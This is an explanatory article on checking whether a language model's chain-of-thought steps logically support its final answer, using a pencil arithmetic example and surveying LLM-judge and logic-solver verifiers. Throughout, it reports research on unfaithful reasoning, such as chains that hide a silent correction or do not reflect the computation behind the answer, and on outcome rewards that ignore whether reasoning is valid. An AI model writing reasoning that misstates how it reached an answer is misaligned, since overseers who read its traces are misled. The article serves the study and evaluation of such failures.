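# Logical coherence between chain-of-thought steps and final answers

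## What it means for a chain of thought to support its answer

A chain of thought is the text in which a large language model works through a problem before it gives a final answer. Researchers first obtained such text by putting worked examples in the prompt, and later found that an instruction like "Let's think step by step" could be enough. Developers now also train for it by rewarding a model when its written reasoning ends in a correct answer. The practice raises accuracy on many tasks. The text also looks like a worked solution, and many people read it as a record of how the model reached its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on the technique and counted 217 whose central claims depend on that reading.

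*Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025), a survey of how researchers grade chains of thought, separates the question, the chain and the answer. A step is one unit of the chain, usually a sentence or an equation, that makes a claim. The boundaries between steps are partly a convention, since some graders split the chain at sentence ends or blank lines and others have a language model split it. The stated answer is the one the model gives, which can differ from the answer its chain leads to.

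### The pencil problem

A shop sells 12 boxes of 8 pencils each, and customers later return 20 pencils. How many pencils has the shop sold, net of returns? A correct chain of thought has two steps, 12 × 8 = 96 and 96 − 20 = 76, followed by the stated answer, 76. The examples below are three faulty versions of this chain.

- Variant A: 12 × 8 = 86, then 86 − 20 = 76, with the answer 76. The product is ten too low and the subtraction makes up the ten.
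- Variant B: the two clean steps, with the answer 66.
- Variant C: "96, so 76", with no mention of the returned pencils.

Barez and colleagues describe the same pattern as Variant A, which they call silent error correction. In their example, a model miscalculates the hypotenuse of a right triangle as 16 when it should be 13, then adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other two sides without flagging the change. With legs of 5 and 12, the miscalculated hypotenuse would give a perimeter of 33, but the model gives the correct 30.

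### Four properties of a chain

Step validity concerns a single step. Let Q be the information in the question, B the background knowledge that competent readers accept (arithmetic, the meanings of words), and s₁, s₂ and so on the steps in order. Step sᵢ is valid when

Q, B, s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁ ⊨ sᵢ

where the symbol ⊨ stands for "entail". Premises entail a claim if it is impossible for all of them to be true and the claim untrue, which is the usual first definition, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence*. Only earlier steps count as premises. Do, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?*, build this restriction into their grading method: the judge sees the question and the preceding steps but nothing later, because a judge who has seen the ending may read its success back into the steps. Not everyone asks for entailment. Lee and Hockenmaier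 report that some graders accept any step that does not contradict what came before, and that graders of mathematics often just ask whether the calculation is correct.

A chain of thought supports its answer if a reader who sees the whole chain, but not the stated answer, would reach that answer.

A chain of thought causally influences the answer if changing the chain changes the answer. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) applies this test to single steps. The experiment shifts the numbers in a step by small random amounts, makes the model answer immediately, and compares the result with the original answer. Steps with a real effect count as "true-thinking", and steps with almost no effect count as "decorative-thinking".

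A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Barez and colleagues ask for a correct causal abstraction of that computation, meaning that the chain can leave out internal operations but must name every factor that mattered and relate those factors correctly. They also list logical soundness as a mark of a good explanation, but say that faithfulness does not strictly require it, because the model's own reasoning can be incorrect.

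Each property can hold while the other three fail:

- Step validity alone: the prompt contains a stray remark that the answer is 66; the model writes the clean steps, omits the remark, and answers 66, as it would have done with no chain.
- Chain support alone: the chain reads "12 + 8 = 96, 96 − 20 = 76", and the model has memorised 76 and gives it whatever the chain contains.
- Influence alone: the chain is a jumble from which no reader could extract 76, yet the model answers 76 with it and 50 without it.
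- Faithfulness alone: the chain reads "I am guessing, probably something in the sixties", the answer 66 is indeed a guess, and the model produces the same guess without the chain.

A jumbled chain can still help a model reach the right answer. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models to write partly scrambled chains, and these models were still much more accurate than one trained to write no chain. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) likewise consider it possible for a chain to be easy to check but have no effect on the answer, or to affect the answer strongly but be too vague to check.

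The guessing case depends on the plain sense of faithfulness, which some researchers would reject. For Barez and colleagues, an explanation is faithful only if the conclusion causally depends on the written reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) similarly requires that the prompt affect the answer only through the chain. A chain that accurately recounts a calculation the model had already finished is unfaithful by these definitions but faithful by the plain one, even though it doesn't influence the answer. So when an experimenter alters a chain and the answer doesn't change, the result shows a lack of influence, but whether it also shows unfaithfulness depends on the experimenter's definition.

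The word "unfaithful" also causes confusion because it has two senses. The grading instructions in *C2-Faith* (2026) call a step unfaithful when it does not follow logically from the previous steps, which is a failure of step validity. Lee and Hockenmaier find that this logical sense is the more common one. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) defines the two senses separately. One definition compares the chain with the correct chain, and the other requires intervention. The paper explains that both are needed because a consistent chain may come from genuine step-by-step reasoning or from explanation after the fact, and the text alone cannot settle which.

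### When the question alone entails the answer

In mathematics, chain support can't also be defined by entailment. Requiring Q, B and the steps together to entail the stated answer would test only whether the answer is correct, because every correct answer would pass with any chain. Twelve boxes of eight and twenty returned pencils, together with arithmetic, leave 76 as the only possible answer, so Q and B entail 76 without any steps. Adding premises never destroys an entailment, so Q and B still entail 76 when combined with variant C, or even with a chain that is irrelevant to the question.

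Logicians call the general form of this problem a paradox of strict implication. *Logical Consequence as Truth-Preservation* derives it from Hugh MacColl and C. I. Lewis's definition, under which p implies q whenever "p and not q" is impossible. A q that cannot be false therefore follows from every p. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relevance Logic*, the premise that the moon is made of green cheese implies that either it is raining in Ecuador now or it is not. Classical logic accepts the inference. Relevance logicians object that the premise has nothing to do with the conclusion, and a person grading a chain of thought has the same objection.

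One remedy is to withhold the question. Yu and colleagues delete every verbatim copy of the answer from the chain, then ask a second model, the verifier, for an answer twice, once with the question and once without. The chain counts as sufficient if the two answers agree. In the pencil example, the clean chain becomes "12 × 8 = 96, 96 − 20 =", and the verifier should reach 76 either way. Variant C becomes "96, so", which gives the verifier no way to reach 76 unless it sees the question and does the subtraction itself. Yu and colleagues stress that the measure is lenient, because a chain can pass while lacking some of the necessary steps. A chain that begins by copying the question would also give the verifier much of the information the test is meant to withhold.

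The other remedy lets the reader see the question but not solve the rest of the problem. The reader may only take the last result as the answer or match it to one of the options. Variant C fails here too, because the reader would have to subtract the returned pencils, which is half of the solution. Deciding how small an inference has to be takes judgement, and annotators disagree. Lee and Hockenmaier mention the step "A part of something is present in that something", which is labelled necessary in one dataset and unnecessary in another.

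Variant C also shows that step validity is a weak requirement. Its "so 76" is valid because 76 follows from 96 and the question, which mentions the 20 pencils. Lee and Hockenmaier note that a step after an omission can still be valid but lacks coherence, their term for a step's preconditions appearing in the steps before it.

### When the steps contradict one another

Contradictory premises cause the opposite problem, because in classical logic they entail every statement. Suppose a chain contains both "the shop sold 96 pencils" and "the shop did not sell 96 pencils". The first claim implies that either the shop sold 96 pencils or the answer is 500. The second claim rules out the first option, so the answer must be 500. The same argument works for any other number, so the chain entails every possible answer.

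This affects ordinary slips, so the definition of step validity given above needs a repair. The first step of variant A, 12 × 8 = 86, contradicts the arithmetic in B. The premises are inconsistent from then on, so any next step counts as valid under the formula, whether it is 86 − 20 = 76 or 86 − 20 = 4. A checker therefore has to test whether the premises can all be true together before testing what they entail. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026), which uses a logic solver to check reasoning written by people, records inconsistent support separately because entailment from inconsistent premises is uninformative. *Entailment-Preserving First-order Logic Representations in Natural Language Entailment* (2025) adds two filters: the conclusion may not introduce names or properties that the premises lack, and the proof must use every premise.

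A grader who has detected the inconsistency must still grade the later steps. The natural way is to judge each step on the figures it uses. Variant A subtracts 20 from 86 and gets 76 instead of 66, so it has two invalid steps. A model that wrote 86 and then 66 would have made one mistake and reasoned correctly from it.

Do and colleagues had experts in mathematics education label whether each step in a solution was relevant to the problem and whether it followed from the steps before it. The solutions already had labels for correctness. Among solutions to grade-school problems with at least one incorrect step, those whose steps were all relevant and all followed from earlier steps reached the correct answer 52% of the time, compared with 24% for the rest. The sample had only about fifty flawed solutions, so the size of that gap is uncertain, but it suggests that following from earlier steps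 and being correct are different things to measure.

### Unstated premises and everyday inference

The wording of the pencil problem does not entail even the clean chain. The solver assumes that every box is full, that the returned pencils came from these boxes, and that a returned pencil no longer counts as sold. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, John McCarthy noticed the same habit in puzzles about crossing a river by canoe, where everyone assumes there is no bridge.

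An argument that leaves out a premise is an enthymeme, and a checker can try to supply what is missing. The method in *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026) adds intermediate premises, then tests whether the premises are inconsistent with the denial of the claim. If they are, the premises entail the claim. But it is always possible to find some premise that makes the claim follow. Adding "If the shop sold 96 pencils, the answer is 76" would completely repair variant C. *VeriCoT* (2025), a method that translates chains into formal logic, addresses this problem by listing the premises it had to infer and having a language model judge whether each is acceptable, so that a chain cannot pass by relying on a premise such as "the sky is purple". The verdict on a step is therefore only as reliable as the decision about which premises belong in B.

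Much everyday reasoning would not be valid even with generous premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* gives the example of someone who sees wet streets and infers recent rain, then remembers that the streets are cleaned on this day and notices that the rooftops are dry. The first inference was reasonable, but the new facts defeated it. Philosophers call such reasoning defeasible, meaning that the premises support a conclusion that could still be false. Aristotle observed that practical life relies on generalisations that hold only "for the most part". Writing exceptions into "wet streets mean rain" would not make it an exceptionless rule, because nobody can list them all in advance.

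A strict entailment test would reject a large share of the sensible steps in a chain about history, medicine or law. This is a good reason to define chain support by what a reader would conclude rather than by entailment, although readers differ in what they know and how much they will accept. It is also a reason to be cautious about failed checks. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* treats a failed entailment as a failure to verify, not as immediate evidence of a logical mistake.

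### Correct answers and supporting chains

An answer can be correct or incorrect, and the chain can support it or not, which gives four combinations. Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Beg to Differ*, use this classification for multiple-choice questions. They remove the final answer from the chain and have a judge pick the option that the remaining text leads to. They count the chain as non-supporting if the judge picks an option other than the removed answer or finds the text inconclusive.

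| | Chain supports the stated answer | Chain does not support the stated answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer (76) | Clean chain | Variant C: without the question, a reader gets no further than 96 |
| Incorrect answer (66) | 12 × 8 = 86, 86 − 20 = 66, answer 66 | Variant B: the steps lead to 76 |

Whether variant A's chain appears to support its answer depends on what the grader removes. If the grader removes only the declared answer, the last step still shows 76, and the chain appears to support it. If the grader also removes the 76 from that step, the reader is left with 86 − 20 and gets 66. Either way, variant A is a false positive, a solution with a correct final answer and an invalid derivation. A grader who checks only the answer will miss the invalid derivation.

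Much of the training behind current reasoning models also rewards answers without checking the reasoning. Puduppully and colleagues cite the published recipe for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning, which bases the reward on the answer's correctness and the output's format, and not directly on the content of the chain. Under this rule, the clean chain, variant A and variant C all earn the same reward, while variant B earns nothing for its two valid steps. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) describes the problem in terms of probability. If the reasoning is in a good or a bad state after each step, the probability of a correct outcome is a sum over every sequence of states that ends well, including those in which the model makes an error and then recovers. A correct outcome is therefore not enough to establish that the reasoning was valid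 throughout.

Rewarding correct answers need not make chains worse, since a valid derivation is one good way to get a correct answer and training may well reinforce it. But the reward doesn't require a valid derivation, and Puduppully and colleagues found invalid chains beside correct answers even in models trained only on valid chains. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with outcome rewards on 40 kinds of reasoning puzzle. The chain's influence on the answer fell on 19 of them, and its sufficiency for an outside reader fell on 17. On the tasks where both measures ended low, a model trained to answer directly, without a chain, did about as well or better.

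## Checking steps with language models

Experts can read a chain of thought and mark its invalid steps, but models produce far more text than experts have time to read. Researchers therefore have another language model do the marking. This checker, which many papers call a verifier or a judge, works in four stages. It splits the chain into steps, finds the premises each step uses, judges whether the step follows from them, and combines the verdicts into a score for the chain. (VeriCoT hands the judging to a logic solver instead.)

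On variant A of the pencil chain, the checker should reject both equations, because 12 × 8 is not 86 and 86 − 20 is not 76. The chain scores zero out of two even though its answer is correct.

Variant C, "96, so 76", is harder to grade because the verdict on 76 depends on which premises the checker receives. The checker should accept the step if given the whole question and reject it if given only the chain.

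### Early methods

Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, built an early collection of automatic scores for chains. They sorted the errors they saw in model-written chains into nine types, including arithmetic slips, missing steps, repetition and bad grammar. Many of their scores measure similarity of meaning. One of them turns each step hᵢ and each sentence sⱼ of the problem into a vector, and finds the sentence closest to the step:

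align(hᵢ) = [1 + maxⱼ cos(hᵢ, sⱼ)] / 2

The chain's score is the mean of this value over its steps. Golovneva and colleagues call the result faithfulness, though it measures closeness to the text of the problem. "12 × 8 = 86" and "12 × 8 = 96" are probably about equally close to a sentence about 12 boxes of 8 pencils, so the score would hardly separate them. Another ROSCOE score looks for conflicts between steps. It uses a natural language inference classifier, which estimates whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither:

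self-consistency = 1 − max p_contradiction(hᵢ, hⱼ), over all pairs with j < i

One clear contradiction anywhere ruins this score. A step that merely fails to follow from the others does not affect it.

Prasad, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *ReCEval*, came closer to testing step validity. They split each step into premise units pᵢ and a conclusion unit cᵢ, then calculate three main scores:

- Entailment within the step: P_entail(pᵢ; cᵢ), the classifier's probability that the premises entail the conclusion.
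- Consistency with earlier material: 1 − maxᵣ P_contradiction(r; cᵢ), where r runs over the problem's sentences and all earlier conclusions.
- Information gain: log g(â | s₁, …, sᵢ) − log g′(â | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁), where g and g′ are trained models that predict the chain's own answer â with and without the new step.

For variant C, the entailment score should be low, because 96 alone does not entail 76. The information gain should be high, because a step that states 76 makes 76 easy to predict. Information gain is therefore a weak measure of whether a step follows.

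Prasad and colleagues inserted errors into human-written science chains and measured how well each score detected them. For invented information, their best score had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.62 for the best ROSCOE score. On model-written solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, the correlation with human ratings of overall quality was only 0.36, compared with 0.28. These figures somewhat overstate the methods' performance, since each is the highest correlation among several scores.

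Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used a chat model, GPT-3.5-turbo, as the checker and made the chain identify its own premises. The model first numbers the facts in the question. It then writes each step with the numbers of the facts and earlier steps it relies on. The checker receives the step and the cited statements, and nothing else from the problem. If V(sᵢ) is 1 for a valid step and 0 for an invalid one, the chain's validity is

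V(S) = V(s₁) ∧ V(s₂) ∧ … ∧ V(sₘ)

so a single invalid step makes the whole chain invalid.

One of their examples resembles variant C. A question gives March's rainfall as 0.81 inches and April's as 0.35 inches less. The model correctly computes 0.81 − 0.35 = 0.46 but cites only the second fact, and the checker rejects the step because 0.81 is not among its premises. Ling and colleagues count this as a reasoning error, but it could equally be a citation error, since 0.81 does appear in the step.

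The tests used six datasets, each with 50 valid and 50 flawed reasoning chains. When GPT-3.5-turbo judged whole chains, it accepted 97% of the valid ones and caught 7% of the flawed ones, for an accuracy of 52%. When it checked each step using only the premises that step cited, it accepted 85% and caught 54%, for an accuracy of 69%. The chains also had a different format in this second test, which may explain part of the gain. A third test kept the new format but gave the model every available premise, and accuracy fell to 57%, so removing irrelevant premises seems to help.

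The method did no better than chance at joining the last letters of a list of words, a task in which each step depends on all the earlier ones. It also missed an error where the model misread a question about how many pennies a girl had and converted her quarters into pennies.

### Comparing checkers with human labels

Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024) published REVEAL, a dataset for testing checkers, in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*. Its main part contains 1,002 chains with 3,360 steps, in which three language models answer questions that need general knowledge, facts about sport or rough estimation. Annotators marked whether each step was relevant, and whether it stated a fact, drew an inference or did both. They checked facts against Wikipedia paragraphs. They checked inferences against the question and earlier steps, assuming that every stated fact was true.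 One example chain gives Texas 39.53 million people and California 39.24 million, then concludes that Texas has more. The inference is valid, although the figure for Texas is wrong.

In 77.3% of the chains, the evidence did not fully support at least one step, while only 18.5% contained a logically incorrect step. The 77.3% figure overstates how common false claims were, because the search for evidence often failed. Jacovi and colleagues examined 40 unsupported steps by hand and found that 21 were factually correct.

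The checkers were worse at judging logic than facts. Jacovi and colleagues report F1, which combines the share of a checker's detections that are right with the share of actual cases it finds. They average it over the classes, so a checker that accepts everything scores badly. The best prompted model, PaLM-2-L, scored 77.6 on inferences, and GPT-3 scored 59.4. All four prompted models were biased towards calling a step correct, as GPT-3.5-turbo was with whole chains. A natural language inference classifier had the best score for deciding whether the evidence supported a fact (88.4) and the worst on inferences (47.3). Its low score on inferences is a reason for caution about the logical scores in ROSCOE and ReCEval, which rely on classifiers of this type.

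Judging steps separately again worked better than asking for one verdict. GPT-3 scored 35.6 when it judged a whole chain at once and 71.9 when Jacovi and colleagues combined its verdicts on individual steps. However, the human labels are uncertain. Annotators' agreement on inferences was 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and Jacovi and colleagues set aside 18% of the chains because the annotators disagreed too much about at least one step.

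*Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four recent models were better at finding flawed steps when given the correct answer. The answer made no significant difference in 11 of 12 comparisons. Without it, the models labelled between 70% and 82% of steps correctly and located the first error in 58% to 66% of cases. *OPV* (Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) found a clearer benefit on a harder set of mathematical solutions, where the reference answer raised DeepSeek-R1-0528's accuracy at spotting flawed solutions from 71.7% to 78.3%. The results may differ because a checker that has the answer can reject a solution with a wrong result without finding the faulty step. This doesn't help with variant A, because its answer is correct.

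### Checking steps against supplied documents

The models in REVEAL answered from memory, and the evidence came afterwards. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) studies models that receive the relevant documents with the question. It calls a step unfaithful if it contains a claim that the documents neither state nor entail, and treats whether the chain reflects the computation behind the answer as a separate property. In the notation used earlier, the documents become part of Q and B shrinks to almost nothing. Even a true statement from the model's memory therefore makes a step unfaithful if the documents don't support it.

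Ten models wrote about 160,000 chains for questions from four datasets. Two datasets contain questions that require facts from several Wikipedia passages, and the other two contain deduction problems from entrance and civil service examinations. Pham and colleagues removed examination questions whose answers needed information beyond the passage.

To find out what kinds of error occur, they used a language model, Qwen3.5-27B, to write free-form descriptions of the faults. They grouped over 30,000 descriptions into 138 clusters by similarity, then merged the clusters by hand into eight categories. When they repeated the process with Gemma-4-31B, they got the same eight categories in different proportions.

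| Category | Example from GRACE |
|---|---|
| *Errors of inference* | |
| Reversed reasoning | The passage says a group needs unity to influence legislation; the step says it needs an inability to unite |
| Wrong argument reading | The step places Napoleon in the alliance that fought against him |
| Rule violation | The passage rules out Canada for Berto; the step sends him there |
| Overreaching claim | "Almost all" becomes "every" |
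| *Errors of grounding* | |
| Groundedness violation | No passage says where a director died; the step infers Rome because his film is Italian |
| Contradiction | The passage says the French won a battle; the step says the Russians did |
| Confusion | The step applies a Dutch term for a type of college to Finland |
| Evidence neglect | The step says a construction date is missing when the passage gives it |

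Three language models then labelled every step. Pham and colleagues took their training set from chains on which the models largely agreed, and their test set from chains on which they disagreed. Two people independently labelled each of the test set's 437 chains, which contain 2,044 steps, and a third person settled disagreements. Agreement between the first two on whether a step was faithful was 0.82 after correction for chance, much higher than in REVEAL.

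| Checker | Separating faithful from unfaithful steps (F1) | Naming the error category (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.5 | 72.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5 | 58.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 77.5 | 58.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.6 | 54.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.6 | 27.2 |
| Qwen3-8B after training on GRACE | 71.2 | 61.2 |

The checkers' instructions included the list of categories. Without it, Gemma-4-31B's score for separating faithful from unfaithful steps fell from 77.5 to 68.8. The comparison between models is not entirely fair, because Qwen3.5-27B was also one of the judges whose disagreements determined the test set. The test set may therefore contain an unusually high share of cases that Qwen3.5-27B finds difficult.

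Of the test chains with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the correct answer. The test set consists of disputed cases, so this figure is not an estimate for chains in general. Some of the unfaithful steps are true. In one chain, the model needed the city where a football club was based, but the documents did not give it. The model recalled that the club's district, Bromma, is in Stockholm and correctly named Stockholm's main airport. A checker that allowed ordinary geographical knowledge would have accepted the step.

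Outside knowledge can't explain the whole figure. On the examination questions, where nearly all the errors are in inference, 47.3% of chains with an unfaithful step still reached the correct answer. Some of those answers may be lucky guesses, since the questions are multiple choice.

### Relevance, coherence and correctness

A single verdict of "valid" or "invalid" may not distinguish between different faults in a step, so Do and colleagues treat relevance, correctness and coherence (their term for following from the preceding steps) separately. For example, after 12 × 8 = 96, the remark that 96 is divisible by 3 is correct but irrelevant.

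They compared their checker, which never sees later steps, with one that reads the whole solution, measuring the accuracy of both against human labels. On grade-school problems, hiding later steps raised accuracy in judging correctness from 59% to 86% for the small model Phi-3.5-mini and from 90% to 93% for GPT-4o. Accuracy in judging relevance and coherence changed less and sometimes fell.

When Pham and colleagues had checkers judge one step at a time without the later steps, Gemma-4-31B's score fell from 77.5 to 67.3, while Qwen3.5-27B's rose from 74.6 to 75.6. Leaving out the later steps prevents hindsight, but it also removes context that can clarify an ambiguous step.

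### Combining the verdicts

Suppose the checker gives each step a score vᵢ between 0 and 1. The weakest-step rule takes the lowest score, min(v₁, …, vₙ), and the averaging rule takes (v₁ + … + vₙ)/n. A chain with 19 valid steps that each score 1 and one invalid step that scores 0 gets 0 under the first rule and 0.95 under the second.

If the answer depends on every step, the weakest-step rule measures validity better than averaging, because one invalid step removes the support for the conclusion. Prasad and colleagues use the weakest-step rule for this reason. With averaging, padding can also raise the score. For example, adding ten accurate restatements of the question would raise variant A's score from 0 to 0.83.

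The weakest-step rule can be too harsh when the derivation does not use the faulty step. In Jacovi and colleagues' scheme, irrelevant steps do not invalidate a chain. Do and colleagues give a solution a relevance score of 0 if any of its steps is irrelevant, but keep that score separate from correctness.

Averaging makes more sense as a training signal, since a model gets some credit for fixing one step out of several. Pham and colleagues added the fraction of faithful steps to the reward for correct answers. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, rewarding answers alone lowered the average faithfulness score from 67.7 to 63.6, and adding the step reward raised it to 74.6. The evaluation also averaged over steps, so it does not show whether fully faithful chains became more common.

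When the step scores are probabilities, the lowest score can be higher than the probability that the whole chain is valid. If 20 steps each have an independent 97% chance of being valid, the lowest score is 0.97, but the probability that all 20 are valid is 0.97²⁰, or about 0.54.

The same arithmetic applies to the checker's mistakes. Imagine a checker that wrongly rejects 3% of valid steps, independently, and rejects a chain if it rejects any step. A valid 20-step chain has to pass 20 times, so the checker rejects

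1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.46

or about 46% of valid 20-step chains. It rejects about 14% of valid 5-step chains and 95% of valid 100-step chains. To keep the figure for 20 steps below 5%, it could wrongly reject no more than about 0.26% of valid steps.

About a third of the rejected chains would therefore be valid if half of all 20-step chains contain one invalid step and the checker catches 80% of those steps. REVEAL's chains average only 3.4 steps, which helps explain why combining step verdicts worked well there.

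A checker's mistakes are unlikely to be independent. If it misreads the question, it may reject several steps for the same reason. With a 3% error rate per step, the share of valid 20-step chains it rejects could range from 3%, if the mistakes always occur together, to 60%, if they never do. Taking the majority of several verdicts on each step would remove most independent mistakes, but checkers tend to repeat their mistakes. In the 2023 experiments by Ling and colleagues, using ten votes per step instead of one raised the acceptance of valid chains from 86% to 92% on simple arithmetic problems, whereas ten independent votes would have raised it to nearly 100%. Judging the whole chain once, with the answer removed, keeps mistakes from accumulating across steps but does not show which step is faulty.

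### Steps the model withdraws

Models that reason at length often try an idea and abandon it. A chain for the pencil problem might read: "The shop sold 96 pencils, so the answer is 96. Wait, customers returned 20. 96 − 20 = 76." The first answer is wrong, but the model corrects it, and the remaining steps form a valid derivation. The weakest-step rule would still give the chain zero. ROSCOE's self-consistency score could penalise the correction, since the new answer contradicts the old one.

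A checker should remove a withdrawn claim from the premises, along with any later step that depends on it, and then check what remains. Here that leaves 96 pencils sold, 20 returned and a result of 76. If a remaining step still relies on the withdrawn claim, the checker should reject that step. It should also distinguish assertions from suppositions. "Suppose nobody returned any pencils" is a supposition, so the checker only needs to check what would follow from it. The checker should still record withdrawn errors separately, because they show how often the model goes wrong before it corrects itself.

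These rules apply only when the model clearly withdraws a step. Variant A moves from a wrong product to the correct answer without comment, so neither step is withdrawn and both are invalid.

GRACE counts errors even when the model later corrects them. In one question, a man sold a bicycle without knowing much about its condition, and the given principle defines fraud as knowingly selling a defective item. The model first accepts that he committed fraud, then notices that he did not know about the defect and chooses the correct option. The annotators marked the first step unfaithful and the correction faithful, so this chain is included in the 49.5%.

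Wu and colleagues first use a language model to condense the long chain into a short solution, leaving out failed attempts, repeated calculations and assumptions the reasoning model later overturned. A second model then looks for the first invalid step. On a new set of about 2,200 expert-labelled solutions, their checker scored an F1 of 83.1 at detecting whether a solution contained an error, compared with 76.3 for the much larger Qwen3-Max-Preview.

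A check that stops at the first error would give variant A the same verdict as a chain that goes from 86 to 66, even though only variant A contains a second error that cancels the first. REVEAL has a similar limitation because it does not define correctness for inferences that follow a logical error.

The condensing model can also correct errors in the reasoning by accident. Given variant A, it might write 12 × 8 = 96 because that is the correct product, and the checker would then approve a derivation that is not in the original chain. The experts who labelled the solutions also read the condensed versions, so their labels would not reveal the change. Deleting the withdrawn steps and leaving the others unchanged would be safer.

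## Checking steps with a logic solver

A language-model checker estimates whether a step follows from its premises. A logic solver can often calculate the answer, but it accepts only formulas, so a language model must first translate the sentences into them. Researchers call this translation autoformalisation.

Most of these systems test entailment by refutation: the solver adds the denial of the claim to the premises and checks whether everything can be true at once. For the last step of the clean pencil chain, the solver would receive

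sold = 96, returned = 20, net = sold − returned, net ≠ 76

and find that the four cannot all hold, so net = 76 follows. Without "returned = 20" it would find values that work, such as returned = 0 and net = 96, and the step would fail. *FaithformBench* (2026), a test of how well systems translate mathematical steps, describes the same search for values that make the premises true and the conclusion false.

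The solver's verdict applies to the formulas. It holds for the original sentences only if the translation keeps their meaning and the list of premises is complete.

### How VeriCoT works

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and Amazon Web Services released *VeriCoT* in November 2025. The system keeps a growing set of formulas that it treats as established. The set starts empty, and each step of the chain goes through up to five stages:

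1. Autoformalisation: a language model translates the step into a formula, using the names and relations it has already defined. If these are not enough, it defines new ones and tries again, up to three times. If it still fails, the step gets the label "untranslatable".
2. Contradiction check: a solver called Z3 tests whether the established formulas entail the denial of the step. If they do, the label is "contradiction".
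3. Entailment check: if the established formulas entail the step, it passes and joins them.
4. Premise generation: if the formulas neither entail nor contradict the step, a language model proposes premises from the question, the source document or common sense. The system drops any that conflict with the established formulas, then tests whether the rest are enough to entail the step. If they are not, the label is "ungrounded".
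5. Judgement of the premises: a language model judges whether the source text supports each premise drawn from it, and whether each commonsense premise is acceptable. The algorithm treats this stage as optional.

A chain is valid if the system finds a consistent set of premises that entails every step.

In the main example, a document grants benefits to any child under 21 who lives with a parent. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, and the question is whether he qualifies in 2023.

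| Step in the chain | Premise the system adds | Source of the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob | The same statement | Question |
| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023 | A person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth | Common sense |
| A child of 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies | A child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies | Document |
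| Charlie qualifies | None | |

The second step becomes age(charlie, 2023) ≤ 18. The established formulas contain a year of birth but nothing about ages, so the step does not follow from them alone. The added premise relates year of birth to age, and the step then follows because 2023 − 2005 = 18. The third step follows from the document because everyone who is 18 or younger is also under 21.

*VeriCoT* says that a claim that Charlie is "at most 15" would be labeled inconsistent because it contradicts the premise about birth years. This does not fit the system's own definitions. A contradiction would require the established formulas to entail that Charlie is over 15, but the premise only implies that he is at most 18, so a 14-year-old Charlie would satisfy both statements. The system also checks for contradictions before it generates premises, when no formula connects a year of birth with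 an age.

The label should therefore be "ungrounded", provided the model finds no premise strong enough to support the claim. To derive a contradiction, the system would also need a lower limit, such as the rule that a person's age is at least the current year minus their birth year minus one, which makes Charlie at least 17. Readers apply this rule without noticing, which is probably why "at most 15" looks like a contradiction.

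### What a pass or a failure tells us

The tests ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, on three datasets. ProofWriter contains small sets of invented facts and rules, BioASQ contains biomedical questions with research abstracts, and SARA contains questions about United States tax law. The table's figures for failing chains were calculated from the published ones.

| | ProofWriter | BioASQ | SARA |
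|---|---|---|---|
| Chains that pass | 45.2% | 25.3% | 15.2% |
| Chains that pass without generated premises | 3.3% | 2.9% | 0.6% |
| Correct answers, all chains | 75.8% | 81.4% | 80.0% |
| Correct answers, passing chains | 94.1% | 84.3% | 87.0% |
| Correct answers, failing chains | 61% | 80% | 79% |

Almost no chain passes without added premises. Even on ProofWriter, where the text contains every rule the problem needs, the pass rate falls from 45.2% to 3.3% when the system cannot add any. Some of the missing premises are too obvious for anyone to write down. In one problem, the system added that the mouse and the tiger are different animals, because a solver allows two names to refer to the same thing unless a formula rules it out.

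Passing is a good sign on ProofWriter, where 94% of the chains that passed had correct answers, compared with 61% of those that failed. On BioASQ the difference is only four points, and since only about 86 chains passed, it could easily be due to chance. On SARA it is eight points, with about 56 passing chains. On these two datasets, a failed check is therefore weak evidence that the answer is wrong. It may be better evidence that the reasoning is wrong, but these figures cannot show that, because they compare the checker's results with the answers. A chain like variant A, with two errors that cancel, would count as a success for the checker if it passed, because its answer is correct.

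Published examples of failed chains show how a sound argument can fail the check. One ProofWriter chain has to prove that the mouse visits the rabbit. Its premises are that the mouse eats the tiger, the tiger visits anything that eats it, the mouse is big if anything visits it, and big things visit the rabbit.

The second rule is that the tiger visits the mouse if anything eats the tiger. The model follows these rules correctly but adds in passing that no other animal eats anything. The system marks that step as ungrounded, and the whole chain fails. The remark is false, since the rabbit eats the dog, but the derivation never uses it.

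A SARA chain failed because it included the qualification "there might be jurisdictional implications", and the solver's language cannot express that something might be true. The model fixed the problem by deleting the sentence.

*VeriCoT* also reports results from having the model rewrite its chain after seeing the results of a failed check. Pass rates rose to 60.1% on ProofWriter, 33.4% on BioASQ and 25.2% on SARA, but accuracy changed by less than two points on each dataset, and on ProofWriter it fell.

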